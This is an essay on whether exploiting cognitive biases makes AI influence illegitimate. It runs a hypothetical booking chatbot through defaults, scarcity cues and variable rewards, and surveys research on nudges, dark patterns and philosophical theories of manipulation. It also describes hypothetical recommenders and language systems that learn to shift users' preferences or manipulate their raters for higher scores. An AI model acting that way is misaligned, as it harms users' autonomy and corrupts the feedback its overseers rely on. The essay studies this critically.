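# Exploitation of cognitive biases as the mark of illegitimate AI influence

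## The claim that influence is illegitimate when it works through a bias

Many AI systems learn from how people respond to them. A video site's recommender adjusts its suggestions to clicks and viewing time, and companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Such systems are optimisers, meaning that they adjust their behaviour to raise a measured quantity such as clicks, purchases or approval. An optimiser can raise its score by serving people better, but also by changing them so that they click, buy or approve more readily. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) described one way a recommender can come to change people. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a recommender that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to move its users towards those tastes.

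Not every change of this sort is bad. Few parents would object if a tutoring program got their child to like mathematics. We therefore need a way to tell which changes are unwanted, and why. One proposal, the bias criterion, is that influence is illegitimate when, and because, it works by exploiting a cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from some standard of rationality. "Illegitimate" here describes how a change came about, regardless of whether it was legal or left the person better off. Forbidding all change would not solve the problem. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* gives AI developers the task of avoiding illegitimate changes to people's values without blocking legitimate ones.

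### A hotel-booking assistant

Suppose a travel company runs a chatbot that searches hotel listings, and rewards it for completed bookings. A traveller asks for a room in Lisbon for a weekend in May. Besides finding a good room, the chatbot can do three things. It can show "only 2 rooms left" beside a listing. It can tick the box for cancellation insurance in advance, so that the traveller pays for it unless they untick the box. And if the traveller leaves without booking, it can send price alerts at irregular times, only a few of which announce a real bargain.

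Psychologists and designers usually explain each option by a bias. The room count relies on scarcity, since people tend to want a thing more, and deliberate less, when it seems to be running out. The ticked box relies on the default effect, the tendency to accept whatever happens if one does nothing. The alerts rely on unpredictable rewards, which can keep people checking more persistently than scheduled ones. This last effect is closer to a habit than to a mistaken judgement, so "cognitive bias" is an awkward label for it. Still, a person who looks at a phone forty times for one useful alert is departing from some standard of sensible choice, which is all the definition requires. Each case involves a lever, the psychological mechanism through which the influence acts, and a cue, the feature of the message or interface that triggers it. Naming the bias does not settle how strongly each lever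 acts, which is an empirical question.

Suppose also that whatever the assistant displays is true, and there really are two rooms left. A false count would be deception, which we can object to without a theory of biases. Deception does not require a false sentence. In *Manipulation* (2025), Cass Sunstein gives the example of a seller who advertises an airline ticket for "just $199" but leaves out fees that bring the total to $299. The bias criterion is useful only where the information is accurate and something still seems wrong.

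### Between argument and force

Influence is the broadest term and covers anything that changes what a person believes, wants or does. Rational persuasion is influence by evidence and argument, which the person can weigh and reject. Some writers reserve the word "persuasion" for this, while others use it for nearly all influence short of force. Coercion works by removing acceptable alternatives. Sunstein ties it to the threat or use of force, but allows that an employer who threatens to fire anyone who will not work on Saturdays is also coercing people. A coerced person may be reasoning perfectly well, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint because it is the best option left.

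Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually consider wrong. Its exact definition is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises the question of whether all influence between coercion and rational persuasion is manipulative and, if not, what distinguishes the kinds that are. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets are a standard hard case. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such pictures may tell smokers nothing new, yet are not clearly manipulative.

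Two kinds of design fall in this gap. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. The usual example is changing the default on an organ-donor form, which can greatly raise the number of registered donors. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the designer's benefit, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a week of emails to cancel. The ticked insurance box fits both descriptions, because unticking it takes a second and the company profits when people do not bother. Classifying the box as a nudge or a dark pattern therefore does not settle whether it is acceptable, and the bias criterion is an attempt to provide a test that does.

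### Three claims in one

The criterion contains three claims, and a critic can accept any of them while rejecting the others.

The bias claim is that the influence really does work through a bias. This is harder to establish than it looks, because much of what people call bias comes from heuristics, simple rules that use little information. One such rule is to pick the hotel that is nearly full, since other guests must have had a reason. How well it works depends on the surroundings, and if full hotels are generally better, the traveller who follows it has not obviously made an error. Writers on AI often don't distinguish heuristics from biases. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) probably states the criterion most clearly in the AI literature. It defines manipulative output as output that exploits "cognitive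 biases and heuristics" or misrepresents information, and that is also likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Exploiting a bias is therefore not enough by itself to meet the definition.

The causal claim is that the influence works because it exploits a bias. If a traveller sees "only 2 rooms left" and books, but would have booked the same room at the same moment without the notice, the notice had no effect. In practice the notice will appear alongside a fair price and a good location, and reading the conversation afterwards will not show which of them led to the booking. Finding out requires comparing travellers who saw the notice with similar travellers who did not.

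Most defenders of the moral claim hold that influence of this kind is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that the method counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it. Sunstein, for instance, allows that a doctor might be right to manipulate a patient to reduce a serious health risk. The usual reason for counting the method as a wrong is that it fails to engage the person's own judgement, though philosophers dispute whether exploiting a bias always fails in this way. A less demanding reason is that people have preferences about how their preferences are formed, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) observe in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. The traveller may be content with the insurance and still resent how they came to buy it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar point about AI influence in general: a desirable goal does not remove the problem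 if the process bypasses reasoning or consent.

Defenders of the bias criterion think that influence is wrong because it exploits a bias. This is a stronger claim than saying that exploited biases usually accompany wrongful influence. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim might think the wrong lies in dishonesty, or in the money the person loses, and would treat an exploited bias as a reason to check for these.

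### Where the idea comes from

The bias claim comes from behavioural economics. In expected utility theory, the economists' standard model, people choose the option whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, are worth most to them. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a critique of that model, and later research in this tradition catalogued regular departures from it, such as the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler concluded that if choices depend predictably on how the options are arranged, whoever arranges them can use nudges to steer people towards what is good for them. Thaler later used the word "sludge" for the same techniques when they serve the person doing the steering. Critics have long suspected that nudges are themselves manipulative, because many of them work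 through these biases.

Research on deceptive interfaces raised this worry about commercial products. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people generally craft these designs by hand to exploit users' biases. For example, someone at a company decides to make the cancel button hard to find, and that person can be blamed for it.

AI safety research added the idea that a system can come to manipulate people without anyone deciding that it should. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) warned that developers may set up training so that a language system gains by manipulating the people who rate it into giving better ratings, a problem known as feedback tampering. They call a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because their rational deliberation was bypassed, they adopted a faulty mental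 state, or the system put them under pressure by attaching a penalty to refusal. "Benefit" here can just mean a higher score on the system's training objective. The definition does not require intention, which helps because it is unclear what it would mean for a booking assistant to intend anything. Kenton and colleagues do not refer to cognitive biases. They also concede that their definition is very broad, since it covers a sad story that plays on the reader's emotions.

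Carroll and colleagues (2023) make the link to biases explicit. They imagine a recommender trained to maximise engagement. The system might do best by drawing users into a long video series and relying on the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to carry on with something because of what one has already put into it. People would then watch the tenth episode because they had watched nine. The case is hypothetical, but the same reasoning applies to the booking assistant. If the assistant tries many variations and keeps whichever ones produce bookings, it may settle on "only 2 rooms left" even if no one at the company has ever read a study of scarcity. Several parts of training can lead a system to this point, including imitation of manipulative human writing. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) argues that the biases are old and that the novelty lies in scale and targeting,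 because AI lets manipulators exploit those biases in very many people at once.

Carroll and colleagues sort accounts of manipulation along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and mention the exploitation of biases only in their examples, not as a criterion. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, has since barred Claude from using "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", though it permits appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a similar rule in a set of values for training a model, and lists bias exploitation as a violation alongside dark patterns and emotional manipulation. It is unclear whether anyone can apply such rules consistently. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) found that current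 frameworks do not reliably separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation in AI agents, which act on a user's behalf.

### Why a test of method appeals

The obvious alternative, judging influence by whether the person's preferences were satisfied, has a problem because the system has changed those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. In his natural state, Bob would never want to see conspiracy videos, but once drawn in, he would always want them. A system scored on how satisfied Bob is at each moment loses 100 points the first time it pushes such videos on him and gains 100 each time after that. Over any run longer than two steps, the best-scoring plan turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one.

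Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences would prevent this if the system starts interacting with him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the highest-scoring plan is to keep him one permanently. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that looks undesirable or is so cautious that the best action in many settings is to do nothing.

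A record of who wanted what and when may not be enough to tell whether influence is legitimate. If the conspiracy videos were replaced with lessons in a language that Bob at first finds tedious and later loves, the arithmetic would be the same, but the influence could look welcome. The difference must therefore come from something outside that record. A natural candidate is how the change came about, which a person applying the bias criterion can examine without first having to settle whether Bob is better off as he was.

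A rival approach measures how much a person's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) estimate how users' tastes would have drifted without the recommender, for example if they had been shown random items, and treat large departures from that path as suspect. They accept that this will penalise some harmless systems. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar "bounded influence" rule, which limits both the total shift in a person's preferences against a baseline and the shift in any single step.

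The two approaches disagree about the booking example. Suppose the assistant shows the traveller, with honest figures, that a night train would save a day and half the money, and the traveller gives up short flights altogether. A rule about size would flag this large, sudden shift in preferences. The same rule would probably allow the ticked insurance box, which costs the traveller nine euros and barely changes what they want. The bias criterion would flag the box and allow the advice about the train, and I suspect most people would too.

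 Under the bias criterion the verdicts are reversed, which seems the better way round.

Measuring the size of an influence does not avoid value judgements either. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and Carroll and colleagues (2023) raise the possibility that users left to themselves would have become more polarised. Judging influence by harm is similarly difficult, because the same advice can help one person and hurt another. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of calorie tracking, which may bring one user to a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. They concentrate on method partly because they think there is much wider agreement that manipulative methods are wrong than about which outcomes are harmful.

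People who agree that exploiting biases is wrong may still disagree about what counts as a bias. Sticking with a default is a bias only if it departs from some standard of rational choice. A traveller who assumes that companies pre-select what most customers want, and who has better things to do than read insurance terms, could defend leaving the insurance box ticked as a reasonable choice.

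## How defaults, scarcity cues and variable rewards change what people do

People can object to the influence of a pre-ticked travel insurance box only if it changes what travellers do. Psychologists and economists have measured effects of this kind for decades. Their evidence is strong for defaults, mixed for scarcity cues, and thin for unpredictable rewards outside the laboratory.

### Defaults

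The best-known field evidence on defaults concerns pensions. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), a retirement plan into which workers pay part of their salary. Employees originally had to sign up. After the change, the company enrolled new recruits automatically and put 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund, unless they opted out or chose a different rate or fund. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that about 86 per cent of recruits took part when enrolment was the default and about 50 per cent when it was not.

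The default also shaped how people saved. A substantial fraction of the automatically enrolled employees kept both the default contribution rate of 3 per cent and the default money market fund, a combination that few employees had chosen when they had to decide for themselves. The company did not assign people to the two schemes at random, so the comparison assumes that recruits from different periods were similar. But differences between recruits seem unlikely to explain why so many of the later ones had this same combination.

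An experiment on organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein shows why the point of comparison matters. When participants counted as donors unless they objected, 82 per cent ended up as donors. When they counted as non-donors unless they signed up, 42 per cent did. In a third group, which had to choose with neither option pre-selected, 79 per cent chose to donate. If that group best reflects what people want, the opt-out form hardly distorted the result, while the opt-in form lost nearly half of the willing donors. A similar check on the insurance box would make some travellers answer yes or no before they can pay.

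Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stay with a default, and all three can apply at once. Leaving it takes effort, even if only to read about the alternatives. People may also take the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it had a reason. Or they may treat the pre-selected option as something they already have, so that giving up the insurance feels like a loss, which tends to weigh more than the gain of saving nine euros. Madrian and Shea thought that people in the pension plan kept the default both out of inertia and because they took it as investment advice.

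*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out with opt-in designs, covering 73,675 people. The average effect was d = 0.68, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the effect was about 27 percentage points. For scale, the paper cites earlier meta-analyses that found effects of 0.23 for nudges towards healthy eating and 0.31 for framing on risky choices. The analysis excluded studies that compared a default only with a forced choice, so the 27 points are the gap between two opposite defaults. A ticked box may shift people by less than that from the answer they would give if asked outright.

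The results varied widely. Forty-six of the comparisons found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Chance differences in who took part explained only about 2 per cent of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer purchases than elsewhere, and seemed to work worse in environmental choices.

To look for reasons, two trained coders rated how far each study's design made the default look like a recommendation, made it look like the status quo, or made it laborious to leave. Defaults that looked more like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects, while effort made no detectable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the null result for effort, because the ratings were rough and few studies varied effort. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for instance, used to let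 people refuse organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

If defaults work partly as advice, they should have less effect on people who distrust whoever designed the choice, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment that found this. A booking assistant that has just found a traveller three good rooms might therefore sell more insurance with a pre-ticked box than a plain web form would with the same box. The meta-analysis can't show whether this happens, because its search for studies ended in 2017.

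### Scarcity cues

In the classic experiment on scarcity, *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) invited 146 female students to take part in what they described as consumer research. Each student saw a glass jar holding either two or ten chocolate chip cookies, tasted one, and rated how much she would like to eat more, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all). Students who saw two cookies throughout gave an average rating of about 4.2, against 5.6 for those who saw ten. Ratings of taste did not differ, so scarcity made the students want the cookies more without making them enjoy them more. A constant shortage also did not significantly raise the price students thought the cookies should sell for.

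The effect was larger when the shortage developed in front of the student. In some sessions a second experimenter came in and swapped the jar of ten cookies for his own jar of two. When he explained that his participants had eaten more than he expected, the average rating was about 2.6, and students priced the cookies at about 66 cents a pound, compared with 46 cents for cookies that had been plentiful all along. When he said that he had taken the wrong jar, the rating was about 3.5. On this evidence, "only 2 rooms left, 8 booked today" should have more effect than "only 2 rooms left".

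Several mechanisms could produce this pattern. The psychologist Timothy Brock had proposed that people value any commodity more the less available it is. Worchel and colleagues suggested that reactance, the resentment people feel when they lose a freedom, explained some of the results. They also considered that people may infer that a food is good because others are eating it. That would explain why shortages caused by popularity raised ratings more than accidental ones, but not why accidental shortages raised them at all, since a mix-up over jars is no evidence of quality. The stronger effect of popularity may not be general, because the psychologist Michael Lynn did not find it when he later pooled experiments of this kind.

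The cookie study also leaves out much of what matters in a booking, because the students had no deadline, spent no money and could not lose the cookie to somebody else. It measured how much they wanted the cookie, whereas the usual complaint about room counts is that they hurry people into paying.

Later evidence is less favourable to scarcity appeals in advertising. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, showed each of 800 people two advertisements for an imaginary phone, one made by humans and one by AI, that both relied on the same single principle, and asked which they preferred. Participants chose the AI version 63.0 per cent of the time when both advertisements appealed to authority, 62.5 per cent when both appealed to the phone's popularity, and 59.5 per cent when both argued from its features. When both appealed to scarcity, they chose the AI version 51.5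 per cent of the time, which is statistically a tie. In their comments, participants were sceptical of urgency whoever had made the advertisement.

Both advertisements in the scarcity pair used scarcity, so the experiment compared how well humans and AI had executed the idea, not whether it works. People can also dislike a pushy advertisement and still buy the phone. There was only one pair for each principle, so a better picture could account for some of the AI's lead on the other principles.

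### Unpredictable rewards

In the 1950s the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner recorded how pigeons pecked a key for food under different rules, known as schedules of reinforcement. Under a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of pecks, say every twentieth, and a bird typically pauses after each meal. Under a variable-ratio schedule, the required number varies around an average of twenty, so any peck might bring food, and birds peck quickly with hardly a break. Animals rewarded only occasionally also tend to keep going for longer once the rewards stop. Slot machines work in much the same way, since each spin has some chance of paying out regardless of the previous result.

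The assistant's price alerts fit this description only in part. Opening an alert is like a spin on a slot machine, because each one might contain a bargain. Checking the phone between alerts is different, because a bargain appears when a hotel cuts its price, however often the traveller looks. Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule, and it usually produces slower, steadier responding.

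Theories of learning explain the effect of rewards through the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected. If a traveller expects opening an alert to be worth V and it turns out to be worth r, the error is δ = r − V. After each alert, the traveller's expectation moves by a fraction α of the error, to V + αδ. If every alert is worth 2 points, V climbs to 2 and the error shrinks to zero. If instead one alert in five is worth 10 points and the others are worth nothing, the average is still 2, but the errors continue indefinitely, at about +8 for a 10-point alert and about −2 for a worthless one. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and other neuroscientists found a signal of this form in monkeys, whose dopamine neurons fired more when juice came unexpectedly and less when expected juice failed to arrive.

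The model so far does not predict that anyone will open too many alerts, though popular accounts of addictive apps often stop at this point. Good and bad surprises cancel out, so V hovers around 2, which is what an alert is worth. Predicting overuse requires an extra assumption, such as that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, as some experiments have found. If a bargain moves the expectation twice as strongly as a dud, V settles where the two effects balance, at 0.2 × 2 × (10 − V) = 0.8 × V, which gives a V of about 3.3. The traveller would then overrate the alerts by two thirds, which could reasonably be called a bias.

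The best-known evidence from social media comes from *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Björn Lindström and colleagues, 2021). The researchers analysed over a million posts by about 4,000 people on Instagram and specialist forums, treating likes as the reward. People posted sooner when they had been getting likes at a higher rate, as a model of reward learning predicts. Popular users might post more for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment in which they controlled how many likes 176 people got for sharing memes on a mock platform. Participants waited about a tenth longer between posts when likes were scarcer.

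This is good evidence that likes act as rewards, but it doesn't support the slot-machine comparison, because the experiment varied how many likes people received and not how predictable the likes were. A test of the comparison would give two groups the same number of likes, one irregularly and the other on a fixed schedule, and see which group kept coming back. Lindström and colleagues also measured posting, whereas most of the worry about phones concerns checking and scrolling. The claim that the irregular timing of price alerts itself keeps people hooked is therefore an extrapolation from research on pigeons and gambling.

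### Dark patterns in shops and experiments

Commercial websites often use some of these techniques. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) built a program that browsed about 11,000 popular shopping sites as a shopper would, opening product pages, filling a basket and going to the checkout. The program collected the text on about 53,000 product pages and grouped similar passages, and the researchers then inspected the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, about 11 per cent of the sites examined, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The count is a minimum because the program missed tricks that depend on colour or layout.

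Nearly two thirds of these patterns were messages about scarcity or urgency, including 632 low-stock messages and 393 countdown timers. To find false ones, the researchers revisited the changing displays every four hours for five days. They found 157 deceptive timers, for example ones where the offer continued after the clock reached zero, but could show deception in only 17 of the low-stock messages. Some of the remaining low-stock messages may have been false but undetected, while others were presumably true, like the booking assistant's room count.

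Mathur and colleagues also matched each type of pattern to the bias they thought it exploited. They linked stock messages and timers to scarcity, and products added to the basket without the shopper's consent to the default effect. They listed no bias for three types: subscriptions that are hard to cancel, subscriptions disguised as one-off payments, and compulsory registration. These pairings are the researchers' interpretation, since a crawl cannot observe what happens in a shopper's mind. If they are right, the bias criterion would miss some of the designs that people find most objectionable.

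Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested how well such designs work in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They recruited Americans for what looked like an ordinary survey, then offered them a data-protection plan that they believed they would have to pay for. People in the control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the accept button was marked as recommended, and declining meant going through further screens and giving a reason. The aggressive version also made people who tried to decline sit through pages of information on a timer and then answer a confusingly worded question.

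In the control group 11 per cent accepted, compared with 26 per cent in the mild version and 42 per cent in the aggressive one. More people quit the survey when the design was aggressive, and those who quit in annoyance would probably have refused, so the last figure could be too high. Strahilevitz (2022), presenting the results to California's privacy regulator, therefore also calculated the rates with everyone who quit counted as a refusal, and got 11, 25 and 37 per cent. Even on that count, the aggressive design more than tripled acceptance of a plan that few people wanted when they had a plain choice.

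Because each version combined several tactics, the totals do not show how much each one contributed. Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a second experiment to separate them. Hiding information, asking trick questions and putting obstacles in the way of refusal were the most effective. Messages that stressed the plan's popularity worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act now did not increase uptake, perhaps because the urgency was unconvincing for a data-protection plan, which cannot sell out as a hotel room can. Luguri and Strahilevitz write that dark patterns typically exploit cognitive biases, but their three strongest tactics can work without one. Two of them left people confused or uninformed, which would lead even a perfectly rational person to make mistakes, and the third made refusal tiresome.

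Survey participants may not care much what they agree to, but Strahilevitz and other researchers have since tested people who had an explicit goal, in an experiment described in the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. More than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake video-streaming site and made six choices about privacy. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option each time. Some participants faced repeated prompts to reconsider, less visible information, defaults that gave away more data, or extra clicks to choose privacy. Several of these designs led people to give up more privacy, including people whose only task was to protect it. Indifference is a less convincing explanation for that group's choices, because the researchers knew what they were trying to do.

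### The dispute over the average effect

Estimates of how well nudges work in general have fallen sharply since 2022. That year, *The effectiveness of nudging* by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults, worked better than information or reminders. Mertens and colleagues saw signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish studies that found an effect and not those that didn't, but thought it did not overturn their result.

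Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data within months, under the title *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). Their corrected average was d = 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. A small study can reach statistical significance only if it finds a large effect. If insignificant results tend to go unpublished, the small studies in print will show larger effects than the big ones, and significant results will be suspiciously common. To correct for this, Maier and colleagues fitted different models of this selection and averaged them according to how well each accounted for the data.

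Such a correction depends on assumptions about studies that nobody can see. Small studies can have larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as researchers recruiting fewer people when they expect a strong effect. The corrected average is also a poor guide to how well any particular technique works. Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive for changes to the structure of choices, the category that includes defaults. They also noted that effects varied so much that some nudges may work well even if the average effect is close to zero.

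Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their set of default studies for publication bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. They cautioned that such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as theirs did. *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent research has found default effects to be smaller and less consistent than the early studies suggested.

*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, uses the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that run trials for government agencies, so it includes trials that were never published. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. Few of the government trials changed a default. Most altered letters and other messages, so the 1.4 points is a better guide to what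 rewording a notice might do than to what pre-ticking a box might do.

Even when a default clearly changes the immediate choice, its effect can fade. *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), by James Choi and colleagues, returned to retirement saving and followed nine American 401(k) plans over a longer period. Many employees left their jobs and withdrew the money, and once the researchers allowed for this, automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 per cent of income. These savers had years to undo the default, while the traveller who pays nine euros for insurance without noticing has only until the checkout page closes.

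## Does exploiting a bias bypass a person's reason?

Suppose the ticked box does sell insurance to travellers who would have declined it if asked. We still need to know why that is worse than selling it to them with a good argument. Defenders of the bias criterion tend to answer that we owe other people influence that engages their reason, and that a bias changes what people do without doing so. On this view, a company that exploits a bias treats its customers as mechanisms to operate when it should be persuading them.

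The idea owes a lot to Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives the modern version, in which manipulation is wrong for much the same reasons as lying, because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that a manipulator sees reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. If the argument works, exploiting a bias is wrong in itself, which is the support the bias criterion most needs. But philosophers dispute every step, especially what it means to bypass someone's reason.

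### What "bypassing" could mean

Taken literally, bypassing a person's reason means producing behaviour without any deliberation on their part. The usual examples are subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts wildly exaggerate how well these work. Still, if a message flashed too quickly to notice could make people go out and buy a drink, it would clearly be manipulation.

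But little else would qualify. The encyclopedia lists ten tactics that one person might use on another, including guilt trips, nagging and making them doubt their own judgement, and none of these shuts out the target's deliberation completely. The booking assistant doesn't completely shut out the traveller's deliberation either. The price alerts come closest, because they work partly by building a habit, but the traveller still decides whether to open each one. And "only 2 rooms left" can hurry only someone who has read and understood it. On the literal reading, then, exploiting a bias is not sufficient for manipulation.

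A weaker reading requires only that the influence escape notice. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defended the best-known version, that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This account fits biases well, since people seldom notice that the wording of a choice has influenced them. People also cannot reflect critically on an influence they have not noticed, which explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy.

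If manipulation has to be hidden, it matters which part is hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that it could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. If hiding how the message was produced is enough, any AI-written text that does not declare itself is manipulative. The insurance box is in plain view, and the traveller can probably guess why the company ticked it, but may not know how strongly a tick affects people. If hiding that is enough, the box is manipulative, but so is a good deal of harmless influence, because many of our decisions come from processes we can't observe.

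Other cases show that manipulation can be open. A guilt trip is hard to miss, and so is a teenager's nagging for a new phone. Klenk adds the example of an estate agent who bakes cookies before a viewing, when the buyers know why the house smells good. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) observe in *Online manipulation* that if manipulation were hidden by definition, anyone who complained about an obviously manipulative advertisement would be making a conceptual mistake.

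Some defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is plain. Others might reclassify guilt trips as mild coercion. A more interesting reply is that people can know about an influence without being aware of it at the time. A traveller may know that booking sites use room counts to hurry people but not think of it while booking late at night. This is plausible, but it makes almost any influence count as hidden whenever the person isn't thinking about it.

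Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation ends once it is exposed, the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it, which shifts the burden away from the manipulator. A company could then presumably make its pre-ticked box acceptable by explaining the default effect beneath it. On the hidden-influence view, exploiting a bias is a typical form of manipulation, but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

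Joseph Raz's account of manipulation does not depend on secrecy. He wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". If this covers all non-rational influence, then exploiting a bias is sufficient for manipulation, as the bias criterion requires, but so is much that seems acceptable. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets would count as manipulative. So would wearing a suit to a job interview to make a good impression, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what someone is like to work with. Klenk notes that people also take most of what others tell them on trust, without conscious deliberation, and this does not make every speaker a manipulator.

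We could broaden the idea of reason so that fear of lung cancer counts as a rational response to the danger. That seems right, but we would then have to say which appeals to emotion are rational, which is close to our original question.

Manipulation can even work through good reasoning. Jongepier and Klenk discuss Moti Gorin's example of a politician who does not care about the environment but learns that voters do. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it and wins office. Jongepier and Klenk think this looks like manipulation, because she uses the voters only as a means to her end. Someone could reply that she is merely insincere, but if she is manipulating the voters, manipulation does not require a bias or any other flaw in the target's thinking.

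These examples also cast doubt on the duty the argument began with. Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that people who fall for manipulation normally still make their own choices. She added that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since it is common in ordinary life and courtship may even require it. Her critics can reply that false beliefs and pressure reduce people's autonomy by making it harder for them to achieve their own aims. Buss seems right that we have no duty to influence each other only by argument. A narrower duty, not to damage other people's reasoning, would allow the interview suit and probably the cigarette packets.

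### Damage to reasoning

Jason Hanna's account is close to this narrower duty. He suggested in 2015 that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On this account, a frightening picture of a diseased lung is not manipulative if it leads a smoker to give the risk the weight it deserves. Exploiting a bias is therefore not sufficient for manipulation, because one bias can correct another. It is not necessary either, because other non-rational means can also make deliberation worse. Whether the room count manipulates the traveller depends on what they would have done without it. If they would have compared three hotels but the room count made them stop at the first, it made their deliberation worse. It may have improved their deliberation if they would otherwise have put off deciding until every decent room was gone.

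Gorin holds that manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it subverts the target's rationality. The assistant might, for example, display room counts only when they are low. Every count would be true, but the assistant would leave out the more useful fact that forty similar hotels still have rooms. It would choose messages because they sell, and they would match what the traveller has reason to do only by luck. If someone set it up to work this way, Gorin's account would count the messages as manipulative. This verdict does not depend on exploiting a bias, because the politician's arguments fail the same test without doing so.

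Massimo Renzo (2025) denies that manipulation bypasses reason. He thinks that manipulators need the other person's reasoning to keep working because they make use of it. On his account, they intentionally interfere with someone's efforts to respond to reasons, so that the person either does the wrong thing or does the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose the insurance is good value for this traveller, but they buy it only because the box was already ticked. They have done the right thing for the wrong reason. If the company aimed at this result, it manipulated them, even though they got a good deal.

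Renzo's account also repairs the last step of the original argument. The comparison with machines was never quite right, because a machine has no judgement to exploit. But a company that turns a customer's judgement to its own purposes uses the customer as a means, which Kant objected to. On this account, exploiting a bias is a typical way to manipulate someone, though not the only one, and it is manipulative only if the manipulator intends the person to fall short.

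Hanna, Gorin and Renzo all need a standard of good reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there are many. Gorin distinguishes two that lead to opposite conclusions about the room count. On a narrow standard, people reason properly if they reason well from the information and preferences they have. The traveller meets this standard, because they believe the rooms are running out, want one and book it. On a broad standard, people must respond to the reasons that actually exist. The traveller fails this one, because forty similar hotels had rooms free and there was little reason to hurry.

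### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

Some philosophers treat manipulation as related to deception but broader, since it can involve more than giving people false beliefs. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Attention also has an ideal, which people fall short of when they dwell on something that matters little to their choice. The room count might make the traveller think about availability when they should be thinking about the noisy street outside. Exploiting a bias is a convenient way to manipulate someone like this, but using misplaced guilt would also work.

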